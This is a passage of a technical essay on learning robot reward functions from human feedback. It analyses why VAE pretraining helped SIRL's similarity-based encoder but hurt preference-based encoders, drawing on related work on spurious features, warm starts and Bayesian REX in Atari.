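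$$L_{\text{sim}} = \max\big(d(\xi_1, \xi_2) - d(\xi_1, \xi_N) + \alpha,\ 0\big) + \max\big(d(\xi_2, \xi_1) - d(\xi_2, \xi_N) + \alpha,\ 0\big)$$

Each of the two terms is a triplet loss with one trajectory as its anchor. The loss is zero when the odd one out is farther from the anchor than the similar trajectory is, by at least the margin $\alpha$. The person only picks the similar pair, so each trajectory in the pair serves as the anchor in one term.

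Suppose the margin is 1 and the embedding has two entries. Trajectories A and B reach the goal by different routes that avoid the laptop, while C passes over it. The person picks A and B as the most similar pair. The encoder currently puts A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (1, 1). The squared distances are 1 between A and B, 2 between A and C, and 1 between B and C. With A as the anchor, the loss is $\max(1 - 2 + 1, 0) = 0$. With B as the anchor, it is $\max(1 - 1 + 1, 0) = 1$, because B is as close to C as it is to A.

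A gradient step of size 0.1, applied directly to the three points, moves A to (0.2, 0), B to (0.8, −0.2) and C to (1, 1.2). The squared distance between A and B falls to 0.40, and the distances to C rise to 2.08 and 2.00. Both terms are now zero, and this query has no further effect until the points move again. (Real training changes the weights of the encoder, which moves the points only indirectly.)

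The loss never compares the embedding with the raw input. If people always group two very different-looking routes together, the encoder can map both to the same point, whereas a VAE's decoder needs the difference to rebuild them. Rotating or mirroring the embedding leaves every distance the same. A linear map can undo either change, so an embedding that reproduces people's distances well should also have low feature prediction error.

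### Two simulated worlds

GridRobot is a five-by-five grid with a laptop and two obstacles on it. The robot crosses from one corner to the opposite one in nine states. The input has 19 numbers: two coordinates for each state and one angle, with seven possible values, that describes how the robot holds its cup at the end. If the robot moves one square at a time and never diagonally, there are at most 70 routes between two given corners, and so at most 490 combinations of route and angle. The simulated person cares about four features: the distance to the laptop, the distance to each of the two obstacles, and the absolute value of the angle.

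JacoRobot simulates a robot arm with seven joints that moves over a table, with a laptop and a person nearby. Each of the 21 states in a trajectory lists the positions of all the joints and objects along with their rotation matrices, which take nine numbers to record an orientation that three could describe. That is how a state comes to have 97 numbers and a trajectory 2,037. The simulated person again cares about four features:

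- the height of the robot's hand above the table
- how upright the hand is
- its horizontal distance from the laptop
- its horizontal distance from the person, where the same distance counts as closer in front of the person than at their side

JacoRobot has infinitely many possible trajectories, so Bobu and colleagues sampled them. They drew 10,000 random start-goal pairs, computed the shortest path between each pair, and smoothly bent each path by applying random perturbations at up to three points.

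The embedding has six entries in both worlds, two more than the number of true features. GridRobot's encoder has two layers of 128 units and about 20,000 weights, while JacoRobot's has about 3.1 million weights.

A program answered all the queries. For a similarity query, it computed the four true features of each trajectory and picked the two trajectories closest in those features. For a preference query, it picked the trajectory with the higher reward, which was always a weighted sum of the same four features. This set-up favours SIRL somewhat, because the simulated similarity answers depend on exactly the features that the experimenters later try to recover, and real people may not compare behaviour so neatly. A similarity answer can also carry more information, because it picks one of three possible pairs. That gives up to 1.58 bits, compared with at most one bit for a preference answer.

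### The methods and the order of training

The experiment compared several ways of getting an encoder. In the table, $N$ is the number of human answers used for the encoder, which ranged from 100 to 1,000.

| Method | What the encoder learns from | Human answers for the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SIRL | Similarity queries | $N$ |
| SIRL with VAE | Reconstruction, then similarity queries | $N$ |
| VAE | Reconstruction | None |
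| SinglePref | Preference queries to one simulated person | $N$ |
| MultiPref, 10 people | Preference queries to ten simulated people | $N/10$ from each |
| MultiPref, 50 people | Preference queries to fifty simulated people | $N/50$ from each |
| Random | Nothing (it keeps its random starting weights) | None |

SinglePref learns from an idealised person who weights all four features equally. An encoder needs only the sum of the features to predict this person's choices, so it can merge them into a single number. That number is of little use for a later user who cares about the laptop but not the table.

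MultiPref reduces this problem by training one reward function for each simulated person on top of shared early layers. Four people with sufficiently different weights could in principle reveal four features, so ten should give good coverage. But the total number of answers, $N$, is fixed, so adding people leaves fewer answers from each. With $N = 1{,}000$, ten people give 100 answers each and fifty give 20 each. With $N = 100$, fifty people give two each.

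Bobu and colleagues first trained the VAE for 2,000 passes over its data, with the usual reconstruction loss and a KL weight of 0.01. For the combined method, they then trained the VAE's encoder with SIRL for 3,000 passes over the similarity answers. This second stage had no reconstruction term in its loss, so the VAE affected the result only through the encoder's starting weights.

In the last stage, each method's encoder received a new reward network with two hidden layers. This network learned 20 new rewards, using 10 to 190 preference queries per reward.

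### Results with and without pretraining

Bobu and colleagues published their results as curves and described them in words, so the direction of each difference is clear but its exact size is not. For SIRL and the VAE, they report the following:

| Result | GridRobot | JacoRobot |
|---|---|---|
| SIRL's feature prediction error | About the same with and without the VAE | Lower without the VAE |
| SIRL's test preference accuracy, $N = 100$ | Much as at $N = 1{,}000$ | With the VAE, about equal to the VAE alone; without it, at chance |
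| SIRL's test preference accuracy, $N = 1{,}000$ | Higher with the VAE | Higher without the VAE |
| Accuracy of the VAE alone | Comparable to the other baselines | Far below the other baselines |

In GridRobot, pretraining made SIRL's learned rewards more accurate but left its feature prediction error about the same. The VAE may have preserved useful information in a form that the neural reward layers could use but a linear map could not. Each method also did about as well with 100 similarity answers as with 1,000. Bobu and colleagues take this as a sign that the task is simple enough for the encoder to need little data, which seems right given that there are a few hundred possible trajectories.

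The number of answers made a difference in JacoRobot. With 100 similarity answers and no pretraining, SIRL's rewards were no better than guessing. That was too few answers to train such a large encoder, and because the encoder was frozen, the preference queries could not correct it. With pretraining, SIRL did as well as the VAE alone. On the face of it, this is the case pretraining is meant for, with few human answers and a large encoder.

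With only 100 similarity answers, pretraining improved SIRL's poor result but still left it less accurate than Random, which starts with random encoder weights and trains the whole encoder on the preference queries. Anyone with so few similarity answers would have done better to leave them out and use Random. Neither Random nor the VAE uses the $N$ similarity answers, so their accuracy does not depend on $N$. In JacoRobot, the VAE did far worse than the other baselines.

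With more answers, both versions of SIRL overtook the baselines. By 1,000 answers, the version without pretraining was ahead, so the effect of the VAE on SIRL in JacoRobot changed from positive to negative somewhere between 100 and 1,000 answers. I find it a little surprising that the pretrained encoder did not catch up, because similarity training could change all its weights and 1,000 answers were enough to train a better encoder from scratch.

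The baselines trained on preferences also had problems. In GridRobot, MultiPref with ten people had a lower feature prediction error than SinglePref or MultiPref with fifty people, and the version with fifty did worse than Random. In JacoRobot with $N = 100$, SinglePref and both versions of MultiPref were about as accurate as Random. Bobu and colleagues were surprised that Random often beat pretraining on preference queries. Their explanation is that an encoder trained on preferences can learn spurious features, which makes it a worse starting point than no pretraining. It is therefore less surprising that a VAE can do harm too, since even an encoder trained on human answers can be a bad starting point.

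SIRL does better than Random, but at $N = 1{,}000$ it uses 1,000 answers before it learns its first reward. Spread over the 20 test rewards, that is 50 extra answers per reward, which is modest next to 190 preference queries. For a single reward, though, the total is 1,190 answers. The experiment gave Random at most 190, so it doesn't show whether Random would have caught up with the same total. A VAE doesn't need these extra answers, which makes its poor result in JacoRobot disappointing.

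### Frozen and unfrozen encoders

Before choosing the versions for the main comparison, the researchers tried each method with a frozen and an unfrozen encoder, and with and without VAE pretraining. The doctoral thesis *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) reprints these tests. They cover 20 combinations in each world, all with $N = 1{,}000$ and 10 to 190 preference queries per reward.

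SIRL did better with a frozen encoder, and every other method did better with an unfrozen one. This supports the other evidence that SIRL's embeddings were better, since further training helps mainly when an embedding has flaws. In JacoRobot, the VAE did much worse than Random even with its encoder unfrozen. Missing information in the embedding cannot fully explain this result, because an unfrozen encoder still receives all 2,037 input numbers.

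SinglePref and both versions of MultiPref did better without VAE pretraining. Bobu and colleagues state this as an overall finding for the two worlds, and they left pretraining out of these methods in the main comparison. The VAE baseline adds one more comparison in each world, because it amounts to Random with pretraining. That makes ten comparisons in all, five methods in two worlds:

| Encoder after the optional VAE stage | GridRobot | JacoRobot |
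|---|---|---|
| Trained on similarity queries (SIRL) | Better with VAE | Better without |
| Trained on preferences, one person | Better without | Better without |
| Trained on preferences, ten people | Better without | Better without |
| Trained on preferences, fifty people | Better without | Better without |
| No further training before the reward stage | About equal | Better without |

Pretraining helped in one of the ten comparisons, made little difference in another and hurt in the other eight. The comparisons are not independent, since those in the same world share trajectories and VAE settings. Still, the results are considerably worse for the VAE than suggested by the usual summary that pretraining helps in simple worlds and hurts in complex ones.

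Bobu and colleagues suggest that the reconstruction loss struggles when the input is long and its parts are correlated, and that pretraining reduces the number of human answers needed when it finds a sensible starting point but does harm otherwise. This fits the SIRL results but does not explain GridRobot, where the input has only 19 numbers and the same pretraining helped SIRL but hurt SinglePref and MultiPref, so the later training stage must matter as well as the input.

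These tests also all trained the encoder on 1,000 answers rather than 100, where pretraining had the best chance of helping the preference methods. With 100 answers, those methods were no better than Random in JacoRobot, so a VAE might have helped them more, although the VAE's own results there give little reason to expect it.

### The user study

Bobu and colleagues then tested SIRL with ten people from their campus, aged 20 to 28 and mostly with a technical background. They simplified JacoRobot by removing the simulated person, which left height above the table and distance from the laptop as the only two features. They told the participants about both features and showed them trajectories in an interface that let them rotate the view and replay the motion.

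Each participant answered 100 similarity queries, and the researchers trained one shared encoder on all 1,000 answers. Each participant then answered 100 preference queries for an assigned scenario with a particular preference. In one scenario, there is smoke in the kitchen and the robot's mug is empty, so the robot should stay far from the table and close to the laptop. The researchers trained a separate reward for each person on 70 of that person's preference answers, tested it on the other 30, and repeated this for 50 different splits.

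The study compared only SIRL without pretraining and Random. SIRL's feature prediction error was about half that of Random. Its test preference accuracy was also higher in all three versions of the test:

| Test | Result of the statistical test | Share of variance due to the method |
|---|---|---|
| Real preference answers | $F(1, 18) = 6.02$, $p = 0.025$ | 25% |
| Real answers from a person whose similarity answers the encoder had not seen | $F(1, 18) = 4.75$, $p = 0.043$ | 21% |
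| Simulated preference answers | $F(1, 18) = 16.11$, $p < 0.001$ | 47% |

The shares in the last column follow from the $F$ values. The second row is the most useful in practice, because it suggests that a new user can benefit from an encoder that other people trained. Pooling people's answers is probably necessary too. In the simulation, SIRL did no better than chance with 100 similarity answers, so one person giving that many to their own robot may not be enough, although the simulation had four features to learn and the study had two.

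The first two results are only just significant, and Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect is much smaller than in simulation. They attribute part of this to the interface. Some participants found the flat view of a three-dimensional scene deceptive and judged similarity differently from different angles. Others struggled to weigh the two features against each other when both changed at once. This second problem is more serious for the method, because similarity queries are supposed to reveal features without depending on how much each one matters to the person. They also admit that by explaining the features in advance they had almost "engineered" what participants paid attention to.

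The study had no VAE arm because the researchers chose their two methods based on the simulated results. All the evidence on VAE pretraining in this work therefore comes from simulated people who never make mistakes. It is hard to guess which way real answers would change the result. Because real answers are noisy, 1,000 of them might carry only as much information as a few hundred simulated ones, and pretraining did raise SIRL's accuracy in JacoRobot when answers were scarce. It is unknown whether it would do so with real people, and whether pretrained SIRL would then beat Random.

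### Similarity judgements in later work

SIRL was the only method that benefited from the VAE, so it matters whether its success extends to other settings. Later evidence is mixed. *What Matters to You?* (2023) applies the approach to robots that learn from camera images. It found that learning a visual reward directly from preference queries would require more answers than ordinary users can be expected to give, and it recommends using all the human feedback to train the encoder instead. It gets its triplets by having people rank trajectories by preference. This makes the embedding depend on a particular preference, which SIRL was designed to avoid.

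*Robots that Suggest Safe Alternatives* (2024) uses SIRL to rank a robot's possible goals by their similarity to the goal that a simulated person has in mind. SIRL ranked the person's preferred goal first 12 times in total, compared with 9 each for a language model and a standard measure of similarity between pretrained embeddings. SIRL had an advantage because it was the only one of the three trained on that person's judgements.

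*Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) studies rewards that should carry over between robots with different bodies, and its results for triplet training are less favourable. One of its methods trains an embedding on triplets drawn from 600 videos. This method performed poorly even though it processed 128,000 triplets (32 in each of 4,000 training steps), while a method that learns a reward directly from preferences had 5,000 comparisons. Every method started from a pretrained image network, so the failure was not due to starting from scratch. A triplet loss with plenty of data evidently doesn't guarantee a good reward, and SIRL's strong results in its own two worlds may be partly due to simulated answers that matched the true features exactly.

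### Limits of the comparison

The experiments don't show why the results differed between GridRobot and JacoRobot, because the two environments differ in several ways. JacoRobot's input is about 107 times as long and far more redundant, but its encoder is also about 160 times as large, its trajectories are continuous and its features are different. Bobu and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so their explanation in terms of long and correlated inputs is plausible but untested. They also do not report how many training runs each curve is based on, how many trajectories the VAE trained on or what margin the triplet loss used. Without the number of runs, it is hard to judge whether a small gain, such as SIRL's in GridRobot, would replicate.

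The VAE was tested with only one KL weight and one embedding length. The embedding's six entries are enough for four features only if the encoder encodes those features. A longer embedding would have left the VAE more room for features with little variance.

The KL weight of 0.01 may also have contributed to the VAE's failure in JacoRobot. It is unclear from the published training details whether the program summed or averaged the reconstruction error over the input numbers. If it summed the error, the variance threshold under the linear theory is 0.005 in both worlds. If it averaged the error, the threshold is about 0.1 in GridRobot and about 10 in JacoRobot. In that case, the KL term would have pushed the VAE much harder to discard information in JacoRobot, and a smaller weight might have improved the result. Repeating the JacoRobot experiment with several KL weights would show how much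 of the failure came from the weight rather than from reconstruction itself.

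## Why the same pretraining could help one method and hurt another

The case for pretraining a reward model's encoder on reconstruction runs in three steps:

1. Reconstruction brings the encoder nearer to the features people care about than random weights would.
2. Later training on human answers keeps the useful part of what the encoder learned and removes the rest.
3. The encoder therefore needs fewer human answers.

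With 1,000 answers, pretraining hurt every method in JacoRobot, so the VAE may have been a bad starting point there. That can't explain the GridRobot results, where the same pretraining helped SIRL but hurt SinglePref and MultiPref.

### Whether reconstruction gives a better start

Bobu and colleagues explain the JacoRobot result by arguing that reconstruction works poorly on long and correlated inputs, which contradicts step 1. Their explanation is plausible there, because the VAE alone did worse than random weights even with its encoder unfrozen.

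We can estimate what a linear VAE would keep in GridRobot by assuming that the robot moves one square at a time between two fixed corners, and that all 70 routes and all seven cup angles are equally common. Under these assumptions, only eight directions of the 19-number input vary. Seven describe the route, with variances of 3.75, 0.98, 0.46, 0.29, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.15. The eighth is the angle, with a variance of 1.10 in radians (in degrees, its variance would be far larger than the route's). An embedding with six entries would keep the angle and the five largest route directions, losing about 4% of the total variance.

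So the VAE probably kept most of the information the simulated person cared about in GridRobot, but its training objective didn't favor storing it in a convenient form. The person's features were the absolute value of the angle and the distances to three objects, and the VAE would have stored the signed angle and some weighted sums of coordinates. That would explain why pretraining raised SIRL's accuracy without lowering its feature prediction error, and why the VAE alone did no better than the other baselines. Step 1 is at best weakly true in GridRobot and probably false in JacoRobot.

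The KL weight may also explain the failure in JacoRobot. If the training code averaged the reconstruction error over the input values instead of summing it, the KL term was effectively about 107 times as strong in JacoRobot as in GridRobot.

The factor of 107 overstates the difference for features that many inputs repeat, because their variance also grows with the length of the input. The difference matters most for features with few copies. For example, a position might appear once in each of JacoRobot's 21 steps, stay constant within a trajectory and vary independently of everything else. Under the linear theory, it survives a summed error if its standard deviation across trajectories exceeds about 0.015, and an averaged error if it exceeds 0.70. If the positions are in metres, these thresholds are 1.5 and 70 centimetres, and few things on a table vary by 70 centimetres. An averaged error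 could therefore account for much of the damage in JacoRobot, but not for the split in GridRobot, where every method used the same KL weight on the same inputs.

### What later training removes

Similarity and preference answers constrain the encoder differently. The loss for a similarity answer depends on distances between whole embeddings, so every entry affects it. The loss for a preference answer depends on one score per trajectory, which doesn't change with entries that the reward layer ignores.

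Suppose that a VAE has kept two features of each trajectory. One is the distance $d$ from the laptop, which people care about, and the other is the position $e$ of the robot's elbow, which they don't. The encoder outputs $(p\,d,\; q\,e)$, and both scales $p$ and $q$ are 1 after pretraining. Equal scales are realistic, because the KL term encourages every entry that the VAE keeps to have a spread of about 1, whether it is relevant or not. Take three trajectories:

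| Trajectory | Distance $d$ | Elbow $e$ |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

In a similarity query, the person picks A and B as most alike, since both keep the same distance from the laptop. With a margin of 1, the two terms of the loss are

$$\max(4q^2 - p^2 + 1,\ 0) + \max(1 - p^2,\ 0)$$

The first term is 4 and the second is 0. One gradient step of size 0.1 shrinks $q$ from 1 to 0.2 and raises $p$ from 1 to 1.2. The loss is now zero, and the encoder scales the elbow a sixth as much as the distance. The elbow still affects the encoding, but further triplets with larger elbow differences would shrink its scale again.

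Now train the same encoder on preferences, with the reward $R = w_1 p\,d + w_2 q\,e$. When the person prefers trajectory X to trajectory Y, the gradient step changes $q$ in proportion to

$$(1 - P)\, w_2\, (e_X - e_Y)$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model gave to the person's choice. If $w_2 = 0$, nothing changes $q$. The reward layer can rank every pair correctly by ignoring the elbow, and the elbow stays in the embedding at full scale. The experimenters then discard this reward layer and attach a new one for the next reward, which has to learn to ignore the elbow all over again. Training on ten or fifty people doesn't help, because if none of them cares about the elbow, none of their answers gives the encoder a reason to drop it.

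An unlucky sample of answers makes things worse. Suppose both weights start at zero and, in the first answer, the person prefers B to C. The person chose B for its distance, but B and C differ by 2 in elbow and only 1 in distance, so the update raises $w_2$ twice as much as $w_1$. Further steps on the same answer also increase $q$. Answers in which the elbow differs the other way would correct this, but a small set may not contain enough of them.

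This is an inference from the two loss functions, since the SIRL study did not measure what happened to irrelevant features. It also doesn't fully explain why pretraining hurt SinglePref. If preference training leaves unused features alone, it should leave useful ones alone too, so a VAE that had kept the route and the angle should have helped SinglePref, which otherwise tends to merge everything into one number. For pretraining to hurt, the irrelevant features must also have correlated with the reward in the training answers, as the elbow does when B beats C, and the learned reward must have come to rely on them.

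### Evidence that preference-trained rewards rely on spurious features

Experiments without VAEs show that this happens easily. In the reaching task of Tien and colleagues, eight of the 13 input numbers did not affect the true reward. Raising the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 increased test preference accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the average true return of the policy trained on the learned reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7, compared with −5.6 for a policy trained on the true reward. Fast-moving states in the training data had slightly higher rewards on average, so the learned reward rose slightly with speed, and the robot arm learned to spin. More comparisons helped in the feeding task, where the success rate rose from 5.7% to 60.3%, so the effect depends on which correlations the data contain.

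In another experiment, Tien and colleagues hid the information about the food from the reward model in the feeding task. A reward layer on a frozen VAE encoder is in much the same position when the encoder has dropped a relevant feature. The success rate was 4.0%, compared with 97.3% when the reward model could see everything the true reward depended on. (The settings differ from those behind the 60.3%.) A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same restricted view, so the view was good enough for feeding. The reward model had put extra weight on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, and on a joint angle and two motor commands that have nothing to do with the true reward. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

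Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, built a cleaner test. A simulated robot faces a large and a small cube, one red and one blue, and the simulated person always prefers trajectories that handle the larger one. Within each task, the larger cube has the same colour throughout training, so size and colour predict the answers equally well. The test then swaps the colours. Rewards trained separately for each task, on 1,000 comparisons with numerical inputs or 500 with images, reached these accuracies, averaged over three training runs:

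| Task | Numerical input, same colours | Numerical input, swapped | Images, same colours | Images, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 98.0% | 54.0% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Push | 100% | 98.7% | 100% | 61.0% |
| Place | 100% | 83.0% | 98.0% | 46.0% |
| Pull | 100% | 86.7% | 100% | 5.3% |

An accuracy of 5.3% means that the reward preferred the wrong cube almost every time, so it was evidently scoring colour.

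Hwang and colleagues' remedy, ReCouPLe, attaches a short reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger". A frozen language model turns the reason into a vector. The method then splits each trajectory's embedding into a part along that vector and a remainder, and one loss trains the part along the vector to predict the answer. The stricter of its two versions adds a loss that requires the remainder to contribute equally to both trajectories' scores. They trained this version on picking and placing together, with the larger cube red in one task and blue in the other. Accuracy on picking after the swap was 82.0%, compared with 60.0% for the same network without reasons. Dropping the loss on the remainder lowered average accuracy after the swap from 87% to 73%.

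Extra comparisons improved accuracy more when they came with reasons. Increasing them from 200 to 2,000 per task raised accuracy on picking after the swap from 57.3% to 69.3% without reasons and from 73.3% to 91.3% with them. With all four tasks together, however, the stricter version did slightly worse on pulling than the network without reasons (86.0% against 90.7%). The simulated reasons were always relevant to the preference, but real people's reasons may not be.

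The loss on the remainder resembles the triplet in the elbow example, because it directly penalises differences that should not matter. But similarity queries would not have solved the cube problem, because no triplet of recordings can separate size from colour if the larger cube is red in every recording. SIRL's triplets could separate relevant from irrelevant features only as far as its randomly sampled trajectories varied them independently.

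None of these experiments included VAE pretraining. They make it plausible that, contrary to step 2, preference training fails to remove harmful features from an embedding, but they don't show that the VAE supplied the harmful features in GridRobot.

### Warm starts and the number of answers

Starting from trained weights may also hurt, whatever those weights encode. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained image classifiers on half of a dataset and then on all of it, and compared them with networks trained on the full dataset from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but the warm-started networks usually did worse on new images. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, an 18-layer network reached 74.4% accuracy with a warm start and 78.0% without one. A plain three-layer network, which is closer to the robot encoders, reached 36.1%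 and 39.4%. Logistic regression, whose loss has no bad local solutions, was hardly affected.

A few passes over the first half of the data were enough to cause damage. Some learning rates and batch sizes removed the damage, but only by making the network forget what it had learned in the first stage, so training took as long as it would have from scratch.

Both stages in that experiment used labels. VAE pretraining is closer to another test, in which Ash and Adams trained a network on one dataset and then trained it further on a different one. This warm start often helped when the second stage had little data and hurt when it had more. For some dissimilar pairs of datasets, starting from random weights was better however much data the second stage had.

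SIRL's results in JacoRobot fit this pattern, since pretraining helped with 100 similarity answers and hurt with 1,000. GridRobot fits less well. SIRL also had 1,000 answers there, but its encoder had about 20,000 weights instead of 3.1 million. It therefore had far more data per weight, yet the warm start helped. Warm-starting damage might explain why SinglePref and MultiPref lost accuracy in GridRobot, but something else would have to explain why SIRL didn't.

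Neither world clearly supports step 3, the saving in human answers. With 100 similarity answers in JacoRobot, SIRL still did worse with pretrained weights than with random ones. In GridRobot, 100 answers were already about enough, so there was little to save.

Ash and Adams propose a simple remedy called shrink and perturb. Before the second stage, they multiply every weight by a factor below 1 and add a little random noise. Shrinking mostly preserves what the network computes but makes its predictions less confident, so old and new examples produce gradients of similar size. In their tests with two different datasets, a factor of 0.3 did at least as well as the better of the warm and random starts. Bobu and colleagues did not try this on the VAE's weights.

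### Distortion of good features

Further training can also damage an encoder that starts with good features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared frozen and unfrozen image encoders on ten pairs of datasets, each made up of a training dataset and one that differed from it. Unfrozen encoders were more accurate on data like the training data, averaging 85% to the frozen encoders' 83%, but less accurate on the shifted data, averaging 59% to the frozen encoders' 66%.

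A small version of their linear theory shows why. Let the true reward be $d + u$, where $u$ measures how upright the cup is, and suppose pretraining has produced exactly this sum as its only feature. The reward layer multiplies the feature by a weight that starts at zero, and it learns from numerical rewards for trajectories in which only $d$ varies. With a frozen encoder, the weight rises to 1 and the reward is correct everywhere. With an unfrozen encoder, the weight and the feature's coefficient on $d$ grow together until their product is 1, ending at about 0.79 and 1.27 in the limit of very small steps. The coefficient on $u$ stays at 1, because no training example involves it. The learned reward is then $d + 0.79u$, which fits the training data perfectly but undervalues uprightness by about a fifth.

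Kumar and colleagues recommend training the top layer first and then unfreezing the encoder, so that less error remains when the encoder starts training. This method beat ordinary fine-tuning by 1 percentage point on familiar data and 10 points on shifted data.

Distortion is a weaker explanation for the robot results. The SIRL study drew its test queries from the same pool as its training queries, and Kumar and colleagues found that unfrozen encoders do better under those conditions. The rewards arguably shifted, since SinglePref trains its encoder on one person's preferences and then uses it for 20 other people, but the theory also assumes good pretrained features, which the VAE did not provide in JacoRobot. With weaker pretrained features, Kumar and colleagues found that unfrozen encoders could do better even on shifted data.

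### Settings that suit one method

The learning rate may explain why the same pretraining helped one method and hurt another, since a rate that works from random weights may be too high for an encoder that already contains useful features. Bobu and colleagues list one set of training settings per method in each world, with no separate settings for encoders that start from a VAE. They trained the preference-based encoders with a learning rate of 0.01 in GridRobot and 0.001 in JacoRobot, where the lower rate was more stable. For SIRL, they used 0.004 in both worlds, decaying over time.

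Preference training also included a penalty on large predicted rewards, with a weight of 10 in GridRobot and 1 in JacoRobot. SIRL's similarity training had no such penalty. If the penalty applied to the average squared score, the gap between two trajectories' scores that minimizes the loss in GridRobot was about 0.1, which gives the person's choice a probability of only 52%. In JacoRobot the figure is 66%. The entries of a VAE's embedding have a spread of about 1. That suits a triplet loss with a margin of similar size, but it may produce scores far too large for a penalty this strong. Early preference training would then mainly shrink the embedding. This could produce the GridRobot pattern even if similarity and preference answers were equally informative, although the published results aren't enough to check this.

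### An experiment that would separate the explanations

GridRobot is the place to test this, because it shows the split between methods and its encoder is small enough to train many times. The experiment would train encoders on similarity queries and on preference queries, from random weights and from a VAE, and then change one thing at a time:

| Explanation | Change | Result if the explanation is right |
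|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction gives a poor start | Start from an encoder trained to output the true features | Every method beats random weights |
| Preference answers leave irrelevant features in place | Start from the true features plus two irrelevant ones | Similarity training shrinks the irrelevant features, preference training does not |
| Warm starts generalise worse | Shrink and perturb the VAE's weights | The preference methods stop losing to random weights |
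| Training distorts good features | Train the reward layer before unfreezing the encoder | The loss shrinks, mainly for rewards unlike those in training |
| Settings favour some methods | Tune the learning rate and penalty separately for each start | The loss disappears |

The most informative change is to start with an embedding that contains the true features plus two irrelevant ones. These features fill its six entries exactly and make step 1 true by construction. If preference training still did worse from this embedding than from random weights, poor reconstruction could not be the cause. Fitting a linear map from the embedding to the irrelevant features after each stage would show how much information about them remained.

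The test should also include queries in which the irrelevant features no longer correlate with the reward. In simulated manipulation tasks, Hwang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between a reward's accuracy outside its training distribution and the success of policies trained on that reward.

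## Reconstruction trained together with ranking: the Atari experiments

In the robot experiments, reconstruction training ended before training on human answers began, so the later training could undo its effects. Bayesian REX, a 2020 method for learning rewards in Atari games, trains its encoder on reconstruction and a preference loss at the same time, then freezes it. When the researchers added reconstruction and three other unsupervised losses to the preference loss, game scores rose in three games and fell in two.

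### Learning from ranked games

The preference loss comes from T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation), which Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019). T-REX starts from 12 recordings of a game, made by programs at different stages of training and ranked from worst to best. This ranking gives 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 preference pairs. The experimenters hide the score on the screen.

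A network scores each moment of the game, as in Christiano and colleagues' work, and a trajectory's score is the sum of those scores. The ranking loss is the usual preference loss on these sums, $-\log P(B \succ A)$ when trajectory B ranks above trajectory A.

To get more training examples out of 66 pairs, T-REX cuts random snippets of 50 to 100 observations from the two recordings in a pair and assumes the snippet from the better game is better. This is sometimes wrong, since a good player can play badly for a few seconds. The snippet from the better game never starts earlier than the other one. Brown and colleagues found that this rule worked better than cutting at random, and they suggest it favours rewards that grow as the game progresses.

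With rankings taken from the true game score, agents trained on the learned rewards beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games. When paid workers ranked the recordings instead, agents beat the best demonstration in five of the eight. The workers' majority choices agreed with the score 59% to 88% of the time, depending on the game.

### Why the encoder has to stay fixed

T-REX produces a single reward function, although many others would fit 12 ranked games equally well. In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) wanted the posterior, which is the whole range of plausible rewards with a probability attached to each. They could then recognise a policy that looks good under some of these rewards and terrible under others.

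The method samples the posterior with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a guided random walk. It starts with random reward weights $w$, changes them slightly at random, and computes how probable the 66 preferences are under the old and new weights. It always accepts a change that makes the preferences more probable and sometimes one that makes them less probable. The list of weights visited is a sample from the posterior, but a useful sample takes a great many steps.

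A frozen encoder makes each step cheap. If the reward of a moment is a weighted sum of the embedding's 64 entries, then the score of a whole game is

$$R(\xi) = \sum_{s \in \xi} w^{\top} \phi(s) = w^{\top} \Phi_\xi, \qquad \Phi_\xi = \sum_{s \in \xi} \phi(s)$$

The encoder processes each recording only once, to compute $\Phi_\xi$. After that, scoring all 12 games under new weights takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. If the encoder also changed, every frame of every game would have to pass through it again at each step. With the encoder frozen, 100,000 samples take about five minutes on a laptop. Older Bayesian methods have to train a game-playing agent for every candidate reward, and training each agent takes more than ten hours on a fast graphics card.

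*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) uses the same idea. It learns linear preference weights on embeddings that are pretrained without rewards and averaged over a segment of behaviour.

Freezing the embedding makes the result depend heavily on it. The ranking constrains $w$ only through the differences between the 12 sums $\Phi_\xi$, and those differences span at most 11 dimensions. The weights are therefore unconstrained by the ranking in at least 53 of the 64 dimensions, so a reward can put weight on features that made no difference to the ranking. Brown and colleagues say that their safety estimates hold only if the pretrained features are good, and they leave detecting a missing feature to future work.

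### Five losses for one embedding

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, tried an early version of the method on embeddings from T-REX networks trained only on the ranking loss. In some games, the resulting posterior was not very useful for ranking policies. They suspected that the features had overfitted to the rankings and planned to add other losses.

The 2020 version adds four self-supervised losses to the ranking loss. Its encoder compresses a stack of four consecutive greyscale frames from 28,224 numbers to 64. This 441-to-1 compression is similar to the 340-to-1 compression of the VAE in JacoRobot.

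| Loss | What a network has to predict from the embedding | What this pushes the embedding to hold |
|---|---|---|
| VAE reconstruction | The four input frames | Everything on the screen |
| Inverse dynamics | The action taken between two successive states | The movement of the player's character |
| Forward dynamics | The next embedding, given the action, five steps in a row | Short-term changes in the game |
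| Temporal distance | The number of steps between two states of one game | Long-term progress |
| Ranking | Which of two snippets comes from the better game | Whatever goes along with better play |

The pretraining loss is a weighted sum of the five losses, with weights chosen by trial and error so that no single loss dominates. The reconstruction loss includes the usual KL term.

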